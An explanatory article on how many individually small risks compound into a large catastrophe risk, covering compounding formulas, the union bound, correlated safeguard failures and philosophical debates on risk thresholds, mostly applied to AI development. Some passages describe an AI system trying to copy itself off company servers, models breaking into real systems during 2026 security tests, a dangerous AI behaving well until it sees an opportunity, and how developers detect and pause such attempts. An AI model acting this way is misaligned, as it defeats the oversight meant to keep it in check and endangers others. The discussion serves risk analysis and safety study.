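# Cumulative risk of catastrophe from many individually acceptable risks

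## How do many small risks add up to a large one?

Cumulative risk is the risk that builds up when people take the same chance of disaster again and again, or when many people each take it once. The risk each time can be tiny while the total risk is large. Suppose that every release of a new AI system carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A single release looks safe enough, but a hundred releases carry about a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe. The same arithmetic applies to flights, floods, and years of running a nuclear reactor.

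The 9.5% is a *cumulative probability*, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens over a stated number of steps or years. In the release example, only this probability accumulates, and any harm comes all at once. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a different process, in which the harm itself builds up through many uses and decisions and no single event makes this apparent. For instance, an institution that keeps relying on similar AI recommendations may entrench one bias across many cases.

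### The chance of getting through every step

To find the chance of a catastrophe across many releases, it is easier to work out the chance that none occurs and subtract it from 1 than to list every way things could go wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the basis for this in a handbook chapter, *Assessing Product Reliability*: a unit either fails or survives, so the two chances must sum to 1.

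Call the risk of one step p. The chance of surviving that step is 1 − p, which in the example is 0.999. Now imagine a million possible histories. In 999,000 of them the first release goes well, and in 99.9% of those, or 998,001, the second goes well too. The chance of surviving both is therefore 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001. NIST applies the same multiplication to a computer with two microprocessors that must both keep working. Each further release multiplies the result by 0.999 again, so the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − p)^n, and the cumulative probability is whatever remains:

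P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 100, the chance of survival is about 0.905 and the cumulative probability about 0.095.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step and that the outcomes are independent. If the risks differ, the overall chance of survival is still easy to calculate by multiplying the individual survival chances together instead of raising one of them to a power. Dependence is harder to account for, because releases may share a hidden flaw, and the total risk can then be quite different.

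| Risk per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 95.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A tenfold cut in the risk per step allows about ten times as many steps for the same total risk. The total depends mainly on how the risk per step, p, compares with 1/n, where n is the number of steps. *Useful Facts and Definitions* (Devadas, 2026), a handout for a computer security course at MIT, illustrates this with biased coins. In n flips, a head will probably come up if the chance of heads on each flip is far above 1/n, and probably won't if it is far below. When p equals 1/n, the cumulative probability is close to 63%, unless n is very small. At a risk of 0.1% per release, the cumulative chance of catastrophe passes one half at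 the 693rd release.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Multiplying the number of steps by the risk of each gives a quick estimate of the total risk when the individual risks are small. For a hundred releases at 0.1% each, the estimate is 10%, close to the true 9.5%. It is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two releases go wrong. A hundred releases form 4,950 pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of both failing, so the double-counting adds about 0.5%. Subtracting that from 10% gives 9.5%, which is correct to one decimal place.

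Engineers often use the shortcut of adding the probabilities together. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a manual for tracing how the failures of parts combine into the failure of a system, calls this the "rare event approximation" and instructs analysts to switch to a more accurate method once the sum exceeds 0.1. Beyond that point the error grows quickly. First Street's *Flood Factor probabilities*, a guide to flood risk for home owners, gives a 67.2% chance of at least one flood in five years for a house with a 20% chance each year. Adding the yearly chances would give 100% over five years and an impossible 200% over ten.

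The product n × p is the expected number of events, or the average count over many repetitions, not a probability. The archived encyclopedia article *100-year flood* gives the example of a flood with a 1% chance each year. The expected count is exactly one per century, but the chance of at least one in a given century is only about 63.4%. About 37% of centuries have no such flood, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. The centuries with two or more bring the average up to one. A catastrophe that nobody survives can't happen twice, so only the chance that it happens at all matters.

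Even where the shortcut fails as an estimate, it holds as a ceiling. This is the *union bound*: the chance of at least one of several events never exceeds the sum of their chances, however the events are related. In symbols, for events B1 to Bn,

Pr[B1 or B2 or … or Bn] ≤ Pr[B1] + Pr[B2] + … + Pr[Bn]

Devadas stresses that the union bound applies whether or not the events are independent. Someone who knows only that each of 100 releases carries at most a 0.1% risk can therefore say that the total risk is at most 10%, without knowing whether the releases share flaws. The bound can also be used to set a limit for each release. Keeping each one below 0.01% is enough to keep the total over 100 releases below 1%. That limit may well be stricter than necessary, since the true total can be far below the sum of the individual risks.

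### Risk per year, per decade and per century

Some risks come in discrete steps, while others are continuous, lasting as long as a reactor operates or a house stands in a floodplain. For continuous risks, the basic quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe in the next unit of time, given that none has happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer, which shows the current speed but not the speed a minute later.

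The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, explains that every year has the same 1% chance of a 100-year flood, whatever happened the year before. The chance of at least one such flood is 26% over a 30-year mortgage and about 63% over a century. Later years are as dangerous as early ones, and they add less to the total only because a flood is more likely to have happened already. A town that has gone 50 years without a 100-year flood still has about a 39.5% chance of one in the next 50.

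Risks from successive periods can be combined by adding their hazards, but not by adding their probabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI development, uses this to convert a monthly risk into a yearly one. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over twelve months. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, so the probability for the year is about 11%. By the same rule, two periods with a 50% chance each have a combined chance of 75%, not 100%. Each period contributes a hazard of about 0.693, the sum is 1.386, and 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75.

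The formula 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T) converts a probability p over a period T into the probability over a period t. Medical statisticians routinely use it because studies report the progress of a disease over different intervals. The review *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries* uses it to put such studies on a common time frame, and notes that it assumes a constant hazard. A 10% chance over a decade becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes. Division is less accurate for larger probabilities, so a 63% chance over a century is about 1% a year, while dividing by 100 gives 0.63%.

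Converting a decade's risk to an annual figure assumes a constant hazard, which limits its use. A 10% risk over a decade could come from ten years at 1.05% each, or from nine nearly safe years and one very dangerous one. The conversion gives 1.05% a year in both cases, so it doesn't help someone decide what to do in the dangerous year.

### More time, more steps, more actors

*Exposure* is how many times, or for how long, somebody takes a risk. In the formulas it is n, or the length of the period. It can grow in three ways, and a measure that limits one may leave another unchanged or even increase it.

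Gan separates time from steps, with a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A deployed AI model can do harm on any day it is in use, so some of the danger grows with every month at a given level of capability. This is the *state hazard*. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, brings a *step hazard*, which depends on how far capability advances and not on how fast. If developers make the same advances at half the speed, the step hazard stays as it was, and the extra months add state hazard. A complete halt removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use go on posing theirs. (Gan's model also has safety research, which lowers both, so it doesn't follow that going slower is more dangerous.)

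The total risk also grows with the number of actors. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total rise of 10%. If each 1% is an independent chance of catastrophe, the exact total is 9.6%. Even if the risk from each company stays constant, the total can grow tenfold as others enter the business.

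### Whose risk, and compared with what?

A risk figure means little unless we know what it covers. For example, in a dry summer forest full of campers, each campfire might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a forest fire.

That 1 in 10,000 is the *absolute risk* of a campfire, meaning all the risk it poses, regardless of the risk others already pose. The term applies equally to an AI system or a whole industry. A campfire's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI company policies, gives example baselines for AI, such as a world where an actor has no access to any AI model, or has only the models available in 2023. The choice of baseline can change the marginal risk a great deal. In an otherwise empty forest, a campfire's marginal risk equals its absolute risk. If other people's fires already have a 90%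 chance of burning the forest down, the new fire makes a difference only in the remaining 10% of cases. Its marginal risk then falls to 1 in 100,000, even though the fire itself is no safer.

A *per-unit limit* is a ceiling on the risk of one step, such as a rule that no campfire may carry more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of burning down the forest. The *total risk* is the cumulative probability across all sources and actors within a stated scope and period, here the chance that some camper's fire burns down this forest this summer. The rule alone doesn't cap the total risk, because it doesn't limit the number of fires. With 500 fires, each at the limit, the total risk is about 4.9%, even though every camper obeys the rule.

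A *risk budget* sets a ceiling on total risk for a stated scope and period, then divides it among the sources of risk. A warden who will accept a 1% chance of losing the forest this summer can issue 100 permits for fires at 1 in 10,000, or 500 permits for fires at 1 in 50,000. By the union bound, the total risk cannot exceed 1% under either plan. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed framework for AI risk regulation, uses the term in a related sense to mean limits on the risk that each component of an AI system contributes. It measures risk as expected harm over a specified time horizon, not as the chance of at least one catastrophe. Expected harms add up exactly, which makes the total easier to calculate, but a budget in those units can treat many small accidents as equal to a slight chance of one enormous accident.

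The risk to one person also differs from the risk that the event happens to anyone. *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), by the safety consultancy Primatech, defines individual risk as how often one person may suffer a given level of harm, and group risk as the relationship between frequency and the number of people harmed. Suppose one flight in 10 million ends in a fatal crash. A passenger who takes ten flights a year runs a yearly risk of one in a million. If airlines make 30 million flights that year, the chance of at least one fatal crash is about 95%. So a passenger can sensibly accept a crash rate that worries an airline regulator.

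When a catastrophe would reach everyone, each person's risk is the same as the total risk. Each person bears the risk of every release by every developer, including releases they never chose to use.

Per-unit limits can look reassuring while allowing a total risk of almost any size. Gan cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which proposed an example cap of 1% existential risk per AI company per month. A company exactly at the cap for a year runs a risk of about 11%. Ten such companies, if their risks are independent, together run a risk of about 70%, even though none of them ever exceeds the cap.

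## When does the simple calculation give the wrong total?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n uses the same p for every step. The exact total gives each step its own hazard rate, h:

P = 1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h2) … (1 − hn)

This version holds even if the steps depend on each other, because each hazard rate is conditional on surviving all earlier steps. If every hazard equals the first, this version reduces to the simple formula. But hazards often drift up or down, and then the simple formula can be very inaccurate.

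### When nobody knows the risk per step

Suppose experts think a technology is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Over a century, the risk is zero if the technology is safe and about 87% if it's dangerous, which averages to about 43%. The simple calculation instead compounds the average yearly risk of 1% over the century and gives a total of about 63%, which is too high.

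The simple calculation gives the wrong total when it averages uncertain yearly risks before compounding them. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is 1%, which compounds to about 63% over a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to zero takes 63 points off that total, but raising it from 1% to 2% adds only about 23, because a catastrophe within the century is already more likely than not at 1%. The average of the two totals is therefore below 63%.

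*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a paper on how people value delayed rewards, gives the general method, which is to calculate the survival curve for each possible hazard rate and then average the curves, weighting each by the probability that its rate is the true one. For example, if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving for a time t is 1/(1 + kt). With a mean of 1% a year, the risk over a century is 50%. The chance of surviving a thousand years is about 9%, compared with about 1 in 22,000 if the rate were known to be 1%.

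Compounding the most likely yearly rate can be even worse than compounding the average rate. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the yearly risk is 0.01% but thinks there's a 10% chance that it is 5%. The risk over a century is then about 10.8%, nearly all of it from the 5% rate. Compounding the most likely rate gives 1%, and compounding the average rate gives 40%.

Surviving a period without catastrophe can also be a reason to lower the estimated risk. In the first example, a safe technology always gets through 50 years without catastrophe, while a dangerous one has only a 36% chance of doing so. After 50 quiet years, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 50% to 0.36/1.36, or about 27%, and the estimated risk for the next year falls from 1% to about 0.53%, although the technology itself hasn't changed. The risk over the next 50 years is then about 17%, compared with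 39.5% for a town that already knows its yearly flood risk is 1% and so learns nothing about it from 50 dry years.

The AI researcher David Krueger used this point to correct himself in *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty*. He had argued that if running an AI system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has about a 95% chance. That is correct if each month's risk is independent of the others. But the 5% might instead be the probability that the system is unsafe at all. If an unsafe system would destroy the world on its first day, the risk over five years is still 5%, and surviving the first day would show that the system is safe. A commenter added that running more copies wouldn't raise the risk either.

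Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference between randomness and ignorance with a die of which you've seen only three faces. Each roll is random, but you also don't know what's on the other three faces, which stay the same from roll to roll. Lohn argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about existential risk from AI, and cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. If he is right, compounding an average of expert guesses about each release will probably overstate the total.

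There are exceptions, though. Another commenter on Krueger's post imagined a well-meaning AI system that fails disastrously on 1% of all possible questions, with nobody knowing which ones. This too is ignorance, but each new question adds a separate 1% risk, and a hundred of them carry a 63% risk of at least one disaster. The total therefore depends on whether the outcomes are independent. Survival is also weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would behave well until it had a good opportunity, since its early years would look like those of a safe one. Krueger counts survival as some evidence of safety, but not strong evidence.

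### When systems or safeguards share a flaw

Ten developers who each run an independent 5% risk of catastrophe together run a 40% risk. If they all rely on the same method, and the only danger is that the method doesn't work, the total is 5%. The real total is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there's a 4% chance of a flaw that would ruin all ten systems, and each developer adds a separate 1% risk of its own. Each developer's risk is then just under 5%, but the total is about 13%.

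Shared flaws have the opposite effect on layered safeguards, because a catastrophe requires all the safeguards to fail, whereas one failure is enough when there are many dangerous systems. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always coincide, the risk is 10%, the same as with one safeguard. Even a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten makes the risk at least 1%, which is 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

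Both effects can occur at once. Suppose there are a hundred releases, each protected by three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If all the failures are independent, the risk is 0.1% per release and 9.5% in total. If the safeguards on each release always fail together, but the releases are independent of one another, the total is over 99.9%. If all the safeguards on all the releases fail or hold together, depending on one shared flaw, the total is 10%. This is close to the total under full independence, but all of the risk now falls on the first release, because if its safeguards hold, so will those on every later release.

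Dung and Mai examined whether seven techniques for making AI systems safe could fail for the same reasons. They considered seven possible reasons, such as a sudden jump in capability or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical and did not measure how often the techniques fail together.

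Two studies have measured how much language models' more ordinary mistakes overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

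I would not read those correlations as the share of catastrophic risk that the systems have in common.

 

Some questions are harder than others, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically depending on how the analysis accounts for this. Forecasts are also difficult to interpret because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. These explanations fit the result from Kim and colleagues less well, because it concerns which wrong answer the models chose, although some wrong answers are tempting to everyone.

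A common cause can also lie outside the models. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that one company, Irregular, was behind the tests at all three developers, and that its spokesperson attributed the incidents to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Counting them as three independent failures would have misjudged both the risk at each developer and the value of fixing one supplier.

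### When one catastrophe is enough

Risks can overlap even if they have no common cause, as with the campfires in one forest. In *marginal risk is bs*, Krueger reasoned that since there are only three to ten leading AI developers, the risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with a deliberately simple model in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The outcome depends on the first superintelligence built, because a safe one would hold back any unsafe ones that came later.

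The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Success leads to doom nine times out of ten, so the total risk is 89.28%. With only two developers, the total risk would be 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%. The third developer adds just 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total, while the first adds 72.

Krueger agreed that his analysis had been too naive and added a footnote to the post. He replied that the analysis becomes more accurate as the risks get smaller. For example, if each developer's chance of success is 1% instead of 80%, the total is about 2.67%, and the third developer adds 0.88 points, almost exactly a third of it.

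He adds in a footnote that more developers mean more competition, which might encourage everyone to take more risks. The commenter's model leaves out this effect. If the third developer's arrival cut every developer's chance of building a safe system from 10% to 5%, it would add 7.84 points instead of 2.88.

### When people react to near misses

The simple calculation can overstate the total risk when developers can respond between attempts at catastrophe. In *Safety Cases*, a report on how developers could justify deploying advanced AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call 1 − (1 − p)^n a "naive model" for this reason. Suppose a developer catches an AI system trying to copy itself out of the company's servers. The developer would probably watch all similar systems more closely, and the next attempt would be less likely to work.

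The report considers an extreme policy, under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear attempt and keeps them offline until it has made a new case for their safety. What matters then is whether an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If each attempt has the same chances, independently of the others, the probability is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

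Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance of detection, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If detection stops further attempts, the total risk is 1/50, or 2%, however many attempts the systems would be willing to make. If it doesn't, a hundred attempts carry a 63% risk. The 2% also assumes that the systems make attempts. If there's only a 10% chance of that, the risk falls to 0.2%.

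Clymer and colleagues point out that attempts aren't really independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn how the controls work. They suggest giving AI systems some practice attempts in testing before measuring how often they succeed.

OpenAI introduced a milder policy of this kind in August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning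 (training by trial and reward). The simple formula doesn't account for pauses like these. But a procedure that allows an hour for detection and review may be too slow to stop a ten-minute attack.

Reacting also doesn't help if the first warning comes too late. Clymer and colleagues discuss how many AI systems could misbehave at the same time, perhaps because a malicious instruction spreads from one to another. A hundred simultaneous, independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, bring the risk back to 63%, because the developer has no time to learn from the first.

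People disagree about how likely a useful warning is. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption of a sudden catastrophe, with no public misbehaviour by AI beforehand, looks weaker than it once did. The incidents of 2026 support this. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which favours halting the development of more capable AI, argues that a warning is useful only if it comes early enough, people blame AI for it, and they respond by restraining AI rather than investing more in it. An AI-assisted pandemic might meet none of these conditions. The post argues that governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic, even though COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people.

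The post is mainly about whether governments would act, which is a harder test than whether a company would fix its own systems. A warning changes the calculation only if it lowers the risk of later steps, and a near miss that everyone dismisses as a minor bug does not.

### When each step is riskier than the last

More capable AI systems may also be more dangerous. Suppose the first release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk doubles with every release after that. The tenth release then has a risk of 5.12%, and the total over all ten is about 9.9%, roughly half of it from the last. Someone who assumed the risk would stay at its initial level would expect a total of 0.1%. Three more releases would bring the true total to about 62%.

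A developer has about a 95% chance of getting through the first nine releases without a catastrophe, so a clean record offers little reassurance about the tenth, which carries more risk than the first nine combined.

The average can still be useful if the risks are known. The ten risks average 1.023%, and compounding that gives 9.8%, very close to the true total. This differs from the earlier case, where nobody knew which of two constant rates was correct. But when risk is rising, the average depends mostly on releases that haven't happened yet.

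Even an endless series of releases doesn't make catastrophe certain if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the first release has a risk of 5.12% and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk cannot exceed 10.24%, however many releases there are.

### When the damage itself builds up

So far, we have assumed that each step either causes a catastrophe or leaves the world intact. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could also destroy civilisation gradually. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe.

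Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off the power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one markets collapse, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too weak and divided to cooperate.

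A rising hazard can represent some of this. Suppose that society faces one serious shock a year, and the first has a 0.1% chance of causing collapse. If each shock weakens society and adds another 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the next, the total risk over 20 years is about 19%, compared with 2% if the risk stayed constant. Surviving a shock therefore raises the estimated risk from the next one, rather than lowering it as it does when the risk is constant but unknown.

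Other kinds of damage don't fit the formula at all. Suppose a lake can absorb 80 barrels of waste, but the 81st kills all the fish. Any one barrel alone carries no risk of killing them, so the formula gives a total risk of zero even though 81 barrels together kill them all. The danger in such a case depends on how close the total is to the threshold.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* adds that counting small failures can miss some of the harm that accumulates. Hearing an answer repeatedly can make it seem more credible, and details that someone shares for separate tasks can reveal much more when combined. The order of events also matters, and a later intervention can undo earlier harm. The evidence that chatbots cause such harm is mixed. The paper cites a study in which three weeks with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were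 with real social interactions. It also cites a four-week experiment that found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the chatbot may not have been the cause.

These effects are a long way from the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, pointing to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread across the world, but not that the world couldn't recover. She also considers the objection that gradual collapse is too complicated to predict, and answers that the complexity is a reason to monitor for early signs and build simulations. Her scenario is a thought experiment and gives no probability, so it can't yet be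 included in a calculation.

### A rule for using the simple figure

Whether the simple formula is suitable depends on how a safe next step would change the estimated risk of the step after it. If the estimate would fall, the simple figure is too high. This happens when the rate is unknown, when systems share a design, or when developers fix problems found through near misses. If the estimate would rise, because the next system is more capable or society is more fragile, the figure is too low. It's about right if a safe step would leave the estimate unchanged, as with a flood risk that hydrologists have measured well.

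For AI, several of these effects probably operate at once and in opposite directions, so it may be unclear whether the simple figure is too high or too low. If the risk of each step is correct, the total is still at least as large as the largest of those risks and, by the union bound, no larger than their sum. For ten developers at 5% each, the total is between 5% and 50%.

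## Can every risk be acceptable and the whole be unacceptable?

Whether people accept a risk depends partly on how many exposures to it they consider at once. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts when most knew that belts work. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At those odds, a driver puts up with the belt on every trip and almost never benefits from it. But the average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. Over 40,000 trips, the same odds give about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

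They tested both sets of figures on 79 people, mostly students, showing one group the odds for a single trip and the other the odds for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 10% of the single-trip group (4 of 41) thought the information would change how often they wore a belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. In the single-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the lifetime group.

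The two groups read different advice as well as different figures. The single-trip group read that wearing a belt is "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it is "quite important". Some of the effect may have come from the advice rather than the figures. The study also recorded only what people said they would do.

Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, went further by observing what people did. They divided 285 people into eight groups. Some saw or heard an advertisement warning that one in three of them would be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving, while others got an ordinary seat-belt message, a film about drunk driving, or nothing. Among those who got both the television and radio versions of the lifetime message, 31% later reported wearing belts more often, compared with 6% of those who got no message.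 The radio versions alone did no better than the drunk-driving film, which didn't mention belts. Observed belt use rose sharply during the experiment, but the researchers couldn't attribute the rise to any message and suspected that the experiment itself had caused it.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, later cited this work as a sign that telling people their lifetime risk can increase actual seat belt use, though the work didn't show this. They also recommended the same approach for flood insurance, since a 1% yearly chance of a flood becomes a 22% chance of at least one flood over 25 years. Describing a risk over a longer period does seem to change what people say about it, but the evidence that it changes their behavior is much weaker.

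People also seem to respond more to the chance of a loss than to its size. The 1978 paper describes a farming game in which players could insure against five hazards, each with an expected loss of $495, for a premium of $500. In the game, 73% of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. Slovic and colleagues thought this understandable, because nobody has time to worry about every unlikely disaster, such as a lift falling or a dam bursting.

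### A threshold for each step

A rule that permits any step with a small enough risk turns this habit into a policy. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and a project consists of 1,000 steps that each carry an independent 0.1% risk of disaster. The rule then leads to a contradiction:

1. Each step has a risk below the threshold.
2. Anyone may take a step whose risk is below the threshold.
3. So each of the 1,000 steps is permissible.
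4. If each step is permissible, then taking all of them is permissible.
5. But taking all of them carries a risk of about 63%, which is not permissible.

Resolving this conflict requires giving up the threshold for acceptable risk, denying that permission to take each risk amounts to permission to take them all, or accepting the 63% chance of catastrophe.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected a fixed threshold below which risks can always be ignored. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Each component in a reactor might then have a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically each day. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, the engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days, making the chance of a catastrophe about 63%. Parfit concluded that we may usually ignore tiny chances, but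 not when we take them very many times or when they affect very many people.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers whether risks that are each acceptable must also be acceptable together. He defends a principle called "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if it's fine to do A whether or not you do B, and fine to do B whether or not you do A, then it's fine to do both.

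Huemer's principle covers only steps that are permissible whether or not the others are taken. Under a risk budget, no step meets that condition, because what is allowed next depends on what people have already done. With a 1% ceiling on the total, the first ten steps at 0.1% are fine and the eleventh isn't, although it's no riskier than the others. A budget can therefore rule out the series without violating the principle.

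A person who restarts the count of risk after every success will go on to attempt all 1,000 steps, and could have foreseen that at the beginning. This is a reason to include the risk of the first ten steps when deciding whether to take the eleventh, though it may seem odd because someone who has come through those ten unharmed has nothing more to fear from them.

### Two skiers and one bullet

Thresholds appeal to people who think that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. If even the slightest chance of killing an innocent person rules out an act, nobody may drive a car, but if only certainty rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies. Ignoring small enough chances avoids both problems, which *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists among the attractions of thresholds.

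Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), objected with a story about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him. You believe that you should shoot a murderer to save his victims but must never shoot an innocent person who doesn't know he is endangering others. You can't tell which kind of person either skier is. Suppose your threshold for the risk of killing an innocent person is 10%, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. You should then shoot the first skier, and you should also shoot the second. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is about 17%, so you must not shoot both.

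Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold is still defensible if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 9% chance that he himself is innocent, but neither can object to the 17% chance that at least one of them is, so on this view you may shoot both.

This reply also helps with an example of Huemer's. If each criminal conviction has a 1% chance of being mistaken, a court that convicts 500 people has over a 99% chance of punishing at least one innocent person. Huemer argues that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent seems to have to reject any workable system of criminal justice. But if only each defendant's own complaint counts, the courts can stay open, because each defendant faces only a 1% chance of unjust punishment.

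The reply is much less help with a catastrophe that would reach everyone, because each person then faces the full 63% risk from our 1,000 steps and can object to all of it. It still has some force if 1,000 different people take the steps, since each can say that their own share is only 0.1%, but this implies that someone exposed to a 63% risk of death has no serious complaint against anyone.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) defends shooting both skiers on different grounds, arguing that absolute prohibitions apply to one choice at a time. For example, someone who thinks lying is always wrong won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. On this view, the 17% is irrelevant because it applies only to the two choices together.

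Jackson and Smith anticipated something like this. Suppose you could kill both skiers with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 17% risk, and it would be strange if you were permitted to shoot them both only by using two bullets. Tarsney answers that you still make two choices, one about each skier, even if you carry them out with one movement. But he agrees that there is only one choice if you have to shoot both or neither. His view therefore permits you to shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which he admits is extremely counterintuitive.

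Likewise, a company that decides on our 1,000 steps one by one may take them all, but it would have to refuse if it had to approve the whole project at the start. So the company could get permission for almost any total risk by splitting up its decisions.

### Risks too small to count

A *de minimis* risk is too small to count in a decision. As Lundgren and Stefánsson point out in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), ignoring a risk this way is different from accepting it. A patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because a medicine is worth it has still weighed that risk, whereas a de minimis risk is left out of the weighing.

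Their main objection is that whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on how we divide it up. For example, suppose a chemical has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each person exposed to it. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance of even one death is about 0.1%, which the town council might reasonably ignore. But if 5,000 such towns do the same, the chemical will kill about five people on average, and the chance of at least one death is over 99%.

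Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a near-certain death can't be too small to count, so the rule would have to apply to the whole population over time. The regulator would then need to consider everyone the chemical might affect in the future, as well as chemicals that companies haven't introduced yet. No regulator can do that, and attempting it would greatly increase the work that the rule is supposed to reduce.

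The same problem can arise within a single decision. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), imagines drilling into a wall that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown asbestos. If he can ignore any risk below 1 in 15,000, he can ignore each type considered separately but not the risk of asbestos overall, because the combined chance is 1 in 10,000.

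Always using the most detailed description available doesn't solve this. Drilling could release any one of millions of slightly different mixtures of dust, and each exact mixture is very unlikely. Someone following the rule would then ignore everything that could happen.

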